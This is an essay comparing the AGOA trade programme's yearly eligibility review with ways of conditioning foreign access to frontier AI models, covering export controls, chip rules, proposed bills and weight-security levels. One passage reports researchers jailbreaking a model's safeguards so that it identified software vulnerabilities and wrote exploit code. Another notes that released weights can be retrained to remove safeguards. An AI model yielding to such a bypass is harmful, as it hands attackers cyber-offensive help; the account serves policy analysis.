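# AGOA's annual eligibility review as a model for conditional access to frontier AI

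## What AGOA offers and what access to a frontier model means

The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) is a United States law, enacted in 2000, that lets eligible countries in sub-Saharan Africa sell most of their goods in the US market free of import duty. Each year the president decides which countries still meet the conditions Congress wrote into the law. A country that no longer meets them can lose the benefit, and presidents have sometimes withdrawn it.

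Frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, raise a similar design problem. A company that sells access to such a model, or a government that permits the sale, may want the buyer to keep safety terms, such as guarding the model against theft or reporting incidents. A yearly eligibility review could be one way to hold buyers to those terms. No one seems to have published a detailed comparison with AGOA, so any comparison has to draw on the text of the law, the economic evidence on trade preferences, and writing on AI governance.

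### Tariff preferences and the GSP

A tariff is a tax that an importer pays on goods entering a country. Suppose the ordinary US tariff on a cotton shirt is 16 per cent. A US retailer that imports $100,000 worth of shirts then owes $16,000 in tariffs. If the shirts come from a country with a full tariff preference, the retailer owes nothing, and the factory that made them can charge a little more or win an order it would otherwise have lost. The size of the advantage is the gap between the ordinary rate and the preferential one. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA)* (2026), the ordinary rate is already zero for about 12 per cent of the products AGOA covers, so the preference gives those products no advantage.

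Tariff preferences are an exception to a basic rule of world trade. Under the most-favoured-nation principle, a country that lowers a tariff for one trading partner must lower it for the others too. Developing countries objected early on that treating very unequal economies equally was unfair. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)* (2023), this objection led a United Nations trade conference to adopt the idea of preferences in 1968, and in 1971 the parties to the world trade treaty of the time waived the most-favoured-nation rule for ten years to allow them. The United Nations' *Legal basis for preferential market access for goods from least developed countries* traces the present permission to a 1979 decision known as the Enabling Clause.

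The rich countries could not agree on a common scheme, so each built its own. *Trade Preferences Outlook 2025* (Ito, Saygili and Manto, 2026) counts 25 markets that now give preferences to the least developed countries, nine of them developing economies. These markets bought about 70 per cent of the least developed countries' exports in 2024. China alone bought 22 per cent and the United States 8 per cent, so the United States is one of several grantors and, for many recipients, not the largest customer.

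The American scheme is the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), which Congress first authorised in 1974. Before it lapsed, it covered more than 3,500 products from 119 developing countries and territories, and another 1,500 products from the 44 poorest. It left out most textiles and clothing because US producers feared the competition. Its authorisation expired on 31 December 2020, and Congress has not renewed it.

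### What AGOA adds

AGOA expands the GSP for countries in sub-Saharan Africa. It covers almost 6,000 products, including everything on the GSP list and many goods the GSP excluded, chiefly clothing and footwear but also luggage and various farm goods. To qualify, a country must meet both the GSP's eligibility criteria and AGOA's own, which together range from workers' rights to US foreign policy interests. Although the GSP has lapsed, African countries in AGOA can still export GSP products to the United States duty-free, while other developing countries that relied on the GSP alone cannot. The African countries must also still meet the GSP's eligibility criteria.

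To qualify under AGOA's rules of origin, goods from an eligible country must travel directly to the United States, and in general at least 35 per cent of their value must come from materials or processing in the beneficiary countries. Exporting countries must also issue documents, called product visas, certifying each shipment. Without such rules, a manufacturer elsewhere could send finished goods through a port in an eligible country and collect a benefit that Congress meant for the beneficiary countries.

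Trade lawyers call AGOA non-reciprocal because the United States lowers its tariffs and the recipient does not have to lower its own in exchange. A free trade agreement binds both sides. Washington has tried to negotiate such agreements in the region, with the Southern African Customs Union in the 2000s and later with Kenya, but has not concluded one. The term "non-reciprocal" can mislead, because a recipient may still have to do a lot. Progress in removing barriers to US trade and investment is among the factors the president weighs, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told Congress in April 2026 that he would work towards a "more reciprocal AGOA". But if the United States ends the arrangement by withdrawing its tariff concessions, a recipient that has made none has none to take back.

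### The size of the programme

The law names 49 countries that the president may designate, and 33 of them are eligible for 2026. Of the other 16, eleven lost their designation, mostly over human rights or the rule of law. Equatorial Guinea and Seychelles graduated, the programme's term for becoming too rich to qualify. Sudan, Somalia and Zimbabwe have never been in the programme. The number of eligible countries will probably fall, since the United States Trade Representative's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on President Trump’s Intent* (2026) announced on 2 November that the president intends to remove Rwanda and South Africa from 1 January 2027.

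South Africa's departure would matter far more than the change from 33 to 31 suggests. US imports using the AGOA preference came to $7.9 billion in 2024 and $5.0 billion in 2025. South Africa supplied $1.6 billion of the 2025 total and the Democratic Republic of Congo $1.4 billion, while Nigeria, Kenya and Madagascar each supplied between $200 million and $410 million. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the top five countries have accounted for an average of 89 per cent of each year's AGOA imports since 2001. Eligibility has brought many of the other countries very little trade.

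These figures measure the value of the goods, but the benefit is the duty that importers did not have to pay, which is only a fraction of that value. The figures also rise and fall with commodity prices and demand. AGOA imports peaked at $56 billion in 2008, and oil and gas made up more than half of the total every year until 2019. In 2025, imports of refined copper under the programme rose about fivefold, while those of passenger cars fell by three quarters.

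The fall in car exports points to a limit of AGOA's preference, which removes only the ordinary tariff. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has added other tariffs that AGOA does not remove. Cars from South Africa now face a 25 per cent tariff that the president imposed under a separate national security law, whatever the country's standing in AGOA. In July 2026 the administration put a further 12.5 per cent tariff on goods from Angola, Nigeria and South Africa, on the ground that these countries fail to keep out goods made with forced labour. The Congressional Research Service names both the new tariffs and doubts about AGOA's renewal as possible reasons for the drop in 2025. Whatever caused the drop, a grantor can greatly reduce a benefit without removing anyone from the programme.

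### A law with an expiry date

AGOA has never been permanent. The original act of May 2000 ran to September 2008. Congress extended it in 2004 to September 2015, and in June 2015 for ten more years. For much of that time, one valuable part of the programme, the "third-country fabric" provision, had shorter terms. It lets the poorer members make clothes from cloth woven anywhere in the world and export them duty-free. Congress first allowed it for only four years, hoping to attract quick investment and then see local textile mills take over, and had to renew it in 2004, 2006 and 2012. The 2012 renewal came in August, the month before the provision was due to expire.

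The programme lapsed on 30 September 2025, and importers had no AGOA preference for about four months. Congress revived it on 3 February 2026, backdated to the day of the lapse. *Reauthorization of Preferential Trade Legislative (PTL) Programs*, a US customs notice from the Cargo Systems Messaging Service, explains how importers could claim back the duty they had paid in between. The refund compensates importers, at least in principle, but does less for a factory that lost orders during those months. The revival was also short. The White House proclamation that put it into effect, *To Implement Certain Provisions in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026*, gives 31 December 2026 as the end date.

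Congress has since moved that date to 31 December 2028. H.R. 6500 began as a bill to extend AGOA, but the Senate replaced its text with a temporary measure to fund the whole federal government, which included the AGOA extension as section 2008. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) replaces "2026" with "2028" in the provisions that set the programme's end. The House passed the bill on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, and the president signed it a day later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

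Two years is a short horizon for someone deciding whether to build a factory. In *US-Africa trade pact extended* (Elimian, 2026), Oge Onubogu of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the extension "does not provide the certainty" that long-term planning needs. Some statistical evidence supports this worry. Ito and colleagues find that over 45 years the exports of the least developed countries grew by 7.6 per cent a year when global uncertainty about trade policy was low and by 2.4 per cent when it was high. But developed countries' exports slowed even more in the same periods, so the figures cannot separate the effect of unreliable trade preferences from that of a bad year for trade in general.

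A country under AGOA therefore faces two risks. The president may find that it has broken the conditions, or Congress may let the programme expire for everyone, including countries that met every condition.

### Three forms of access to a model

AGOA's benefit and the point where the grantor controls it, the US border, are both fairly clear. "Access to a frontier model" can mean several quite different things, and the biggest difference is how easily a grantor can take them back.

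Training gives a developer a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which make up the model together with fairly standard software. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but those without the weights have to ask someone who has them.

Access through an application programming interface (API) is the easiest form to revoke. The model's weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and the customer's software sends requests over the internet and receives answers. Every use passes through the provider, which can log requests, refuse some of them, slow a customer down, replace the model with a newer version or cancel the customer's credentials. Cancellation takes effect at once and needs no cooperation from the customer. This form is the closest to AGOA, where each shipment has to pass US customs and the duty-free rate can stop applying. The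 customer keeps the answers it has already received, as an exporter keeps the money from past sales.

Hosted weights are a middle case. The provider places the weights in the recipient's own data centre, under a contract and usually some technical protection, such as encryption that only approved machines can undo. Arrangements range from sealed servers run by the provider's staff to machines administered by the recipient's engineers, where the provider relies on inspections and promises. In every version, the recipient physically possesses hardware with the model on it. If relations break down, the provider can demand that the recipient delete the weights, but whether the model stops running depends on the recipient's good faith or on how well the technical protection works.

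Released weights are the least revocable form of access. The provider hands over the files without technical restrictions or publishes them for anyone to download. A licence may still forbid certain uses, and a court may enforce it against a company within its jurisdiction. The provider can withhold its next model, but it cannot recall files it has already released, because they are easy to copy and every copy works as well as the original. Anyone who holds the files can also retrain the model to remove the developer's safeguards.

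All three forms of access require specialised chips to run large models at a useful speed. Under API access, the provider supplies the chips. A recipient of hosted or released weights needs its own chips or a cloud company willing to rent them out, and a large national service needs a great many. Chips resemble AGOA's traded goods more than weights do, because they cannot be copied like a file and a supplier can refuse the next shipment. However, chips already delivered keep working for years.

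### A hypothetical recipient

A hypothetical national cloud operator, a state-backed company, runs data centres for the public sector in a country with no frontier developer. It buys API access to a frontier model from a US provider and passes it on to hospitals, which use it to summarise patient records, and to ministries, which use it for translation and sorting correspondence. The service has gone well, and the operator now asks to host the weights itself.

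The operator's reasons are respectable. Patient records would no longer leave the country, hospitals would not lose the service whenever an international cable failed, and no company or government abroad could switch the system off overnight. The last reason creates the problem, because giving the hospitals that security means the provider can no longer withdraw access.

AGOA's terms fit this case reasonably well. The operator is the recipient, and the hospitals are in roughly the same position as African exporters because they depend on an eligibility that someone else has to maintain. The operator might also resell access to customers the provider would never have approved, which resembles the problem that AGOA's rules of origin address for goods. A provider could also make access less valuable without closing the operator's account, by raising the price or serving a weaker model, just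 as new tariffs can erode AGOA's benefits without any country being removed.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Under AGOA, the US government alone grants access, though the president and Congress share the power to do so. The operator's access to a frontier model may depend on both the company that sells it and a government that can forbid the sale, and the two may disagree about when to cut it off. The operator also pays for access, so a company that cuts it off loses revenue, whereas the United States resumes collecting duties when it removes a country from AGOA.

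Expiry also works differently for hosted weights. If Congress does nothing before the end of 2028, the duty-free rate ends and customs officers charge the ordinary one. API access can end in the same way, on the day a contract runs out. But a model hosted in the operator's data centre will keep serving the hospitals after the licence expires, unless somebody has built in a mechanism that stops it.

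## How access to frontier AI is controlled and what has been proposed

In June 2026 the United States government cut off foreign access to two AI models already in use worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It is the closest real event to what the cloud operator fears, though it involved API access, which is the easiest kind of access to revoke.

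### The Mythos and Fable order

Anthropic, a leading US developer, released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find software flaws and exploit them better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to find software flaws and repair them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack.

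According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to block access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

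The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but there are two accounts of the reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested less capable models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same exploit. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos.

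On either account, ordinary customers had done nothing wrong. Under AGOA, the president removes a country for reasons specific to that country, usually its government's conduct, which the government can at least try to change. In June 2026, the alleged fault lay with the provider's safeguards or an intruder, and customers abroad, such as hospitals and banks, could not have fixed it.

If the operator's service had run on Fable 5, its hospitals would have lost their record summaries that Friday. The operator could have switched them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover. Greenberg Traurig warns that such a switch may need separate checks against validation procedures, promises to customers and sector rules. A hospital would probably want those checks done before using a different model on patient records.

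### Who got access back first

The government partly reversed itself two weeks later, on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that certain "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter as exempting the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption therefore let a Canadian engineer at a named American company use the model but did not extend to Canadian companies. Fable 5, the public version, stayed under the restriction.

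Allied governments had already asked for exemptions. At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, Britain requested an exemption for its citizens and companies, and the German broadcaster DW reports that Washington refused. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a New York Post interview in which an official called any exemption for another country "completely illogical". Human Events is partisan and the official is anonymous, but DW's account supports the main point. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* cites three diplomats who told Reuters that G7 leaders were discussing a plan to admit "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The two reports are compatible because Washington could refuse an immediate exemption and still discuss a later scheme.

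Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended that offer within days, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. European organisations already using the model through Glasswing lost access without notice and were given no date for its return, The Next Web (2026) reports.

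On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

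- early access to new models and their safeguards for testing,
- quick warning of serious jailbreaks,
- staff and computing power for joint research,
- work towards a common security standard for the industry.

It presents these as a mix of existing practice and new proposals. It is unclear whether the government insisted on any of them or whether the new classifier alone would have been enough.

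Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer than the public. Anthropic had planned to add 150 organisations in over 15 countries, and at the start of July it was still working out the expansion with the government. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access again when it sees fit. In the same article, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asks that partners help set the standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

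Chatham House objects to a ban on foreign nationals on security as well as diplomatic grounds. Such a ban also shuts out allied safety institutes, which test models and share their findings, so everyone has less evidence in a crisis. Removing a country from AGOA causes no comparable loss of safety information, because the United States learns little about the safety of its own market from importing goods such as Kenyan clothing. It may learn a good deal about an American model from British testing.

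### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the letter's two legal grounds as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

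The harder legal problem is whether anything left the country, because the weights of Fable 5 stayed on servers under the provider's control while users abroad sent questions and received answers. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has traditionally taken "release" to mean the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code, and a Fable user sees neither code nor weights. The department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill now in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think it lacks that power.

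The department's best answer is probably distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If a foreign laboratory can acquire part of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay replies that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. The analogy is good but doesn't quite settle the matter. Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models, and a court might treat a known practice differently from a theoretical risk.

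An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the order a week later.

A transfer of weights probably does count as a release, so the government has firmer legal authority over the hosted weights that the operator wants than over the API access it already has. In practice, though, API access is easier to control, because a provider can cut it off at once but may be unable to stop a model in the operator's data centre. No general American rule on weights is currently in force. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it was rescinding it.

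### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

Ten days before the Mythos order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which seemed to rule out such a measure. It told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability in cyberattack and defence. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. It also gives no one a right to enforce its terms in court, so a recipient could not rely on it to challenge a decision.

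The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order does not itself define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary review has gaps if large developers do not take part. Developers have mostly taken part. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, said publicly that it did so at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. It released the models more widely after the administration reportedly approved this on 8 July.

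In mid-July, CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would go further by requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to get government approval for the lists of partners they had previously drawn up themselves (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official denied this to reporters, saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). CNBC relied on unnamed sources, so OpenAI's own statement about GPT-5.6 is better evidence, though it shows only that the government asked and OpenAI agreed.

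The administration finished the framework in early August, showed it to a few companies at the White House and decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who were briefed. Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source says officials have not clearly defined either term. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. The model stays in a high-security environment during that time, and even the developer's staff may have only limited use of it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished in September.

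Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The framework's 30 days of testing would be most valuable for these models, since no one can recall them after release. An exemption may help smaller American companies compete, but it also means that a recipient left off a list of trusted partners can look for an open model instead, and several of the strongest are Chinese.

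*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October by the legal outlet Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single measure amounts to a licence, but argues that the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and in practice approves the public release date. A developer can decline, but every developer has seen what export controls did to Anthropic. Conner works for a progressive think tank that opposes the administration on many issues, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who criticises the administration for regulating too much, uses nearly the same phrase.

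The description fits June and July 2026 well, but it is harder to judge for the months since, because a secret framework might be stricter or looser than its critics suppose. Conner proposes that Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would mainly protect developers and the American public. Conner also lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which the operator would need to know before signing anything.

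The administration also wants to sell American AI abroad. A programme that President Trump created in July 2025 bundles infrastructure, tools and models into ready-made systems for allies. Selected companies get faster export licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). State-backed cloud operators are the sort of customer the programme is meant for, but in June 2026 the government was prohibiting the newest version of the product it was promoting.

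### Controls on chips

The Validated End User programme, which dates from 2007, lets the US Commerce Department approve a foreign buyer in advance, so that suppliers can ship controlled goods to it without a separate licence for each order. In 2024 the department opened the programme to data centres that want advanced AI chips. Applicants must describe their customers and security, accept visits from US officials and file regular reports. A committee drawn from several departments must vote unanimously to admit a buyer but can remove one by majority vote.

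This resembles AGOA more closely than the Mythos order does. The recipient is on a published list, knows the terms and keeps its place while it meets them. In August 2025 the department announced that Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, would lose this status for their factories in China, and gave them 120 days to apply for ordinary licences. In December, Reuters reported that the government had instead approved their equipment shipments for 2026 on a yearly basis. The administration made the change because it thought the old arrangement was too generous. Neither company had to break a condition to lose the status.

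Under a newer rule, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced AI chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been renting time abroad on chips they could not import. The rule is roughly equivalent to AGOA's rules of origin for shirts, but applies to computing power. If the operator rented its spare capacity to a Chinese company, its next order of chips might need a licence, even if it guarded the hospitals' data well.

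### Three bills in Congress

None of these arrangements rests on a law that Congress wrote for frontier models. As of 4 December 2026, members had made three major proposals for such a law, and none had passed. The news outlet Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

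Proposed US laws differ mainly in how much they demand of developers. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", instead of in the security services. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harmful acts by their models, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would begin after 18 months.

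Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. All three bills place duties on developers. A foreign recipient country would be affected, since its hospitals could not use a blocked model either, but it would not itself be under review.

### Proposals that put conditions on recipients

Academic proposals come closer to AGOA, because several of them make a state's access to something valuable depend on how it regulates AI. The best known, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel et al., 2023), proposes a new international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI meets agreed standards. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to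 those countries. The design borrows from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the governments inspect the airlines.

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries rather than companies, so an operator with a highly secure data centre could still be denied chips because its government lacks adequate laws for other private laboratories. Similarly, under AGOA, a well-run clothing factory loses its duty-free entry when the president removes its country from the programme. Trager and colleagues accept this drawback because only governments can bind every developer within their borders. A provider concerned mainly with protecting its own model's weights might prefer to assess the operator directly.

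In a 2025 essay on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states could import advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. He modelled the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the agency on the inspectorate that checks nuclear sites. Chips suit this purpose because few companies make them. However, a country that lost its certification could no longer import advanced chips but would keep those it already had. Chip-level licensing, under which chips run only with a valid authorisation, could close that gap.

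The conditional AI safety treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 is conditional in a different sense, because it places conditions on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of their models, information security and governance, and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. Because the treaty governs whether developers may continue, it is less useful for deciding whether a hospital service abroad should keep a finished model. However, anyone hosting model weights would also need information security audits like those it proposes.

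*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Claire Dennis and colleagues, distinguishes three things that a leading AI country could share: resources such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, and money from their sale. One motive for sharing is to strengthen partnerships on AI governance, which makes benefit sharing similar to a trade preference. Another is to help countries decide their own technological future, which is hard to reconcile with a benefit that a foreign government can cancel each year. The operator's request for hosted weights comes from this second motive. The report surveys these options and their difficulties without settling on one scheme with its own inspectors and penalties. A related 2026 proposal by Gomes, for safety-conditioned exports, treats exports as the benefit and safety as the condition.

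All of these proposals are stronger on the conditions for a benefit than on the procedure for withdrawing it. AGOA's procedure is 25 years old and quite ordinary. A statute sets the conditions, officials hold a hearing and review every country each year, and a country gets 60 days' notice before it loses its benefits. The government gave the users of Fable 5 none of these safeguards. The table below leaves out the three bills, which regulate developers, and the survey by Dennis and colleagues.

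| Arrangement | Published conditions | Fixed timetable | Public hearing | Notice before withdrawal | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOA | Yes, in the statute | Yearly review | Yes | 60 days for termination | The president can restore eligibility |
| Mythos and Fable order, June 2026 | No | None | None | None | Lifted after 18 days, with no published test |
| Voluntary framework, August 2026 | No, the text is secret | Up to 30 days' testing before release; no yearly review known | None known | None known | None known |
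| Validated End User programme | Yes, in regulations | Regular reports, but no common yearly decision | No | 120 days in the 2025 chipmaker case | Ordinary licences or a new application |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Yes, in regulations | None | No | Depends on the licence | A new licence application |
| Certification of states (Trager and colleagues; Belfield) | Yes, as international standards | For the certifying body to set | For the certifying body to set | For the certifying body to set | Meeting the standards again |

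## The conditions: from "continual progress" to safety terms

AGOA has more than twenty conditions in two lists, section 104 of the act and the criteria borrowed from the GSP. What would count as failing varies a good deal from one condition to another.

### Aims and prohibitions in section 104

Six of the items in section 104 are aims. A country must either have achieved each one already or be "making continual progress" towards it:

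- a market economy that protects private property and limits price controls, subsidies and state ownership,
- the rule of law, political pluralism and fair trials,
- the removal of barriers to US trade and investment,
- policies that reduce poverty and widen access to health care and schooling,
- a system to combat corruption and bribery,
- protection of workers' rights, including the right to organise, a ban on forced labour and a minimum working age.

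The next two conditions are prohibitions with no reference to progress. A country must not engage in activities that undermine US national security or foreign policy interests. It also must not commit gross violations of human rights or support international terrorism, and it must cooperate in international efforts against both.

Some of these conditions mainly serve the grantor. A Kenyan garment worker gains directly from the right to join a union, but much less obviously from her government's agreement with Washington on foreign policy. Congress listed the removal of trade barriers among the aims, between fair trials and poverty reduction, so a country can satisfy that condition by making progress. The condition on security and foreign policy is a flat ban, but it is vague because the law does not define "undermining", as the Congressional Research Service points out. A government could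 reasonably wonder whether a United Nations vote or a port call by a rival navy counts. Past decisions may not give it much guidance. The official statement on removing South Africa and Rwanda cited trade barriers and threats to US security but gave no specific examples, according to Gumede and Imray (2026), in *Trump administration will cut South Africa and Rwanda from the AGOA trade program*.

### What the GSP criteria add

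The GSP statute has eight bars to eligibility, and most of them protect American interests. They exclude, for example, a country that seizes American-owned property without compensation, or one that joins a cartel that withholds vital commodities and disrupts the world economy. Others concern terrorism, workers' rights and the worst forms of child labour. The president can waive several of the bars, including those on expropriation, terrorism and workers' rights, but not the one on cartels. To do so, he must find that the country's eligibility is in the national economic interest and give Congress the reasons. An AGOA country must still comply with Section 104's own ban on supporting terrorism, which has no waiver.

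The statute also lists seven factors that the president must take into account, such as a country's level of development and its protection of intellectual property, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them.

Workers' rights appear three times across the two lists, as an aim, a bar and a factor. A government with weak labour law can pass all three if it has a credible reform under way, because even the bar applies only to a country that "has not taken or is not taking steps" to grant the rights.

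The termination clause in the U.S. Code complicates this scheme. It requires the president to remove a country that is not making continual progress in meeting the requirements, which include the prohibitions as well as the aims. Read literally, the clause could let a government that commits gross violations of human rights stay in the programme by committing fewer of them each year. Congress can hardly have intended that. Until 2015, section 104 had its own termination clause, which applied the progress test only to the six aims. In out-of-cycle reviews, the president must instead act on finding that a country "does not meet" section 104. "Continual progress" in not giving away a model's weights makes no sense, so anyone copying AGOA's text for AI would do well to omit the general termination clause.

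### Progress tests and thresholds

Suppose an inspector scored each country's protection of workers from 0 to 100. A threshold of 60 would exclude a country scoring 20, however hard its government was working, and would give that government little reason to aim for 30. A progress test would admit the country at 20 and keep it in if it rose to 25. This suits a programme that partly aims to encourage reform in poor countries, many of which could not pass a demanding threshold.

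The drawback is that nobody can say exactly when such a country has failed. The law sets no minimum pace, so it is unclear whether a country that reaches 25 and stays there for two years has stopped making continual progress. Nor does the law have a rule for weighing a better labour code against worse courts. A country that slips from 80 to 75 is just as hard to judge, because it may still "have established" the protection while moving backwards. A progress test also gives governments a reason to hold back some reforms so that they have something left to show next year. A threshold lets a recipient stop trying once it is safely above it, but at least both sides know what the threshold is.

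Most AI proposals set thresholds for access. For example, under the Secure Chips Agreement in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), a state whose AI regulation was improving but not yet certified would get no advanced chips. Belfield does expect the regulation to tighten over time. Developers would first tell their government how they protect a model's weights, and would later have to meet codified security standards.

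### Security levels for model weights

The obvious scale for such standards is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts, lists 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels by the type of attacker each should withstand. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

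| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
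| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers |

One of the settings RAND had in mind is a separate organisation running the model on its own premises, which is what the cloud operator has asked to do. SL2 would be too low for the operator, because it does not cover insiders and the operator's engineers would work beside the machines every day. SL5 is out of reach. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft's design also cuts the protected network off from all external networks, so a model running there could not answer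 requests from hospitals across a country.

That leaves SL3 or SL4. The hospitals only want summaries of patient records, but the weights contain everything else the model can do, including any skill at breaking into computers. If intelligence agencies would make an effort to steal the model, SL3 is not enough.

Developers may not meet the standard themselves. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. These are estimates, and Belfield's is two years old. If they are still roughly right, a provider that demanded SL4 would be asking more of the operator than of itself, and a thief would steal the weights from the provider instead. The requirement therefore makes sense only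 if it applies everywhere the weights are stored.

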